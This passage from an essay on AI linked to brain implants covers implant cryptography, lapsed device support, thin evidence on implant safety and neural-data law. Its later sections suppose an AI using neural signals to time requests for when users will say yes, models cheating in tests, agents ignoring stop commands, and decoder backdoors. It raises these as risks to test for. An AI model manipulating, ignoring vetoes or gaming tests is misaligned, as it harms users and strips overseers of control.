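Switching to the new standards once would not be enough, because replacements can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how its researchers had used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. No one was at risk because HAWK wasn't protecting any working systems, but a manufacturer that had chosen it for an implant would now have to replace it. Otto (2026) rightly concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness depends on being able to change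 algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them.

Replacing an implant's signature scheme takes planning, because the manufacturer has to send the new scheme in an update signed with the old one while the old one is still trustworthy. Once it isn't, the implant can't distinguish a real replacement from a forgery. A sensible design would therefore include a reserve scheme from the start, based on different mathematics. It would also have spare memory and processing power, which the FDA recommends for future patches generally.

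Changing the cryptography protects only what the implant sends afterwards. It does not protect encrypted recordings that someone has already copied, which is the problem Bagley and colleagues raised.

### When support ends

Section 524B requires companies to provide patches but sets no minimum number of years for doing so. The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users when support is due to end and prepare a process for transferring the risk to them, including a warning that the risk will grow. A hospital that receives this warning can disconnect an old scanner or buy another, but people can't patch their own implants, so transferring the risk to them mostly means telling them about it.

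This has already happened to people with neural implants, in cases that involved no hacker or software flaw. Second Sight, an American company, sold a retinal implant that gave some blind people limited artificial vision. It ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting the device around 2020, leaving customers with implants they could no longer count on anyone to repair. Rita Leggett lost her seizure-warning implant when NeuroVista ran out of money.

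A merger company would need to set money aside before its first operation. If removing or replacing an implant cost $50,000, a company with 10,000 users would need $500 million, about twice what Merge Labs has raised. It could reduce that amount by building implants that keep their basic functions without its servers, and by depositing the designs and software with an outside body that could pass them to another manufacturer. It would also have to deposit the keys used to sign updates, or the new manufacturer could not update the implants.

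The body may also limit how long an implant lasts, but there is little evidence about this. Tu (2026), a review of the safety of implanted BCIs published in October, found that studies are small, sometimes include the same participants, often lack complete long-term follow-up and measure exposure differently. Suppose two companies each report three infections in 30 patients. If one followed its patients for a year and the other for five, the first has an infection rate of 10% a year and the second 2%, but both could advertise the same result. Even if none of the 30 patients had a complication, the true complication rate could be nearly 10%.

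Tu proposes keeping a common set of records from before the operation until the person stops using the implant. Losing an ability the person had come to depend on would count as a safety issue. The proposal still needs testing at several hospitals. Tu also warns against treating any type of implanted BCI as generally safe, so the evidence falls far short of what one would want before implanting healthy people.

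### Laws on neural data

The FDA leaves most privacy questions aside, so protection for an American user's recordings depends partly on which state they live in. In *When Thoughts Go Digital*, Mathews and Kim (2026) describe the state laws as of February 2026. Colorado was the first state to add neural data to its privacy law, in 2024. Companies there must give clear notice, obtain consent, assess the risks of processing the data and take reasonable steps to secure it. California's privacy law has covered neural data since January 2025 and protects it at the same level as health and banking records. Connecticut and Montana have also passed laws.

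The MIND Act, a federal bill that senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how to protect neural data. It would not by itself give users the rights that Colorado's law does.

In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which makes EEG headsets, to delete brain data its headset had collected from a former senator. The right to deletion is valuable, but if a company has already trained a shared BCI decoder on someone's recordings, deleting the recordings doesn't remove what the decoder learned. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, which gives governments common principles but doesn't bind them.

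The state laws rely mainly on consent, but consent means little from people who can't realistically refuse an implant. A person might also agree to let an AI read their neural signals in order to help them, without realising that it can use the same signals to time its requests for when they are most likely to say yes. Laws about collecting and securing data are poorly suited to stopping this, because the company can do it without leaking or selling anything.

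### A checklist for a merger proposal

The table covers American device rules, which are strongest on the implant's security and weakest on the AI. If a company presented the AI as part of a medical device, the FDA could ask for evidence that the AI was safe and worked as claimed. But neither section 524B nor the cybersecurity guidance provides a test of whether a connected agent respects a veto, cheats on a task or changes what its user wants.

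| What the proposal should state | Do medical-device rules cover it? |
|---|---|
| How the connection keeps the AI's goals tied to the person's | No |
| Which AI model it uses, how often that model cheats in tests, and who approves a replacement | No |
| Which actions wait for the person's approval, and who selects them | No |
| How the user can stop the link, the stimulation and the AI separately, without relying on the decoder | Partly, through advice on physical controls |
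| How the implant checks who is sending commands | Yes, in the security review before sale |
| How the company will find, disclose and patch flaws | Yes, required before sale |
| Which software components the system contains | Yes, required before sale and recommended for trials |
| How the company can replace the cryptography | Partly, through advice on strong methods and updates |
| What limits the implant places on stimulation, whoever sends the command | Partly, through safety review and advice on checking data ranges |
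| How the company looks for backdoors and drift in the decoder | Partly, since a correctly signed decoder can still contain a backdoor |
| Whether users still consent after a long period disconnected | No |
| Who checks whether updates change users' preferences, and can stop them | No |
| Who holds the neural data, for how long, and what deletion removes | Mostly no, though some state privacy laws apply |
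| Who pays for support or removal if the company fails | No, apart from advice to announce the end of support |

Until a regulator tests the AI's conduct, an assessor can ask the company to pay for an independent trial that uses simulated neural signals instead of a person's brain. The testers could give the AI ordinary tasks and send a "stop" command at awkward moments, such as just before it finishes. If it obeyed in all 300 runs, its true failure rate would probably be below 1%. That would be reassuring for an agent that opens YouTube, but at a rate just under 1%, an agent that received ten stop commands a day would still ignore about 36 a year.
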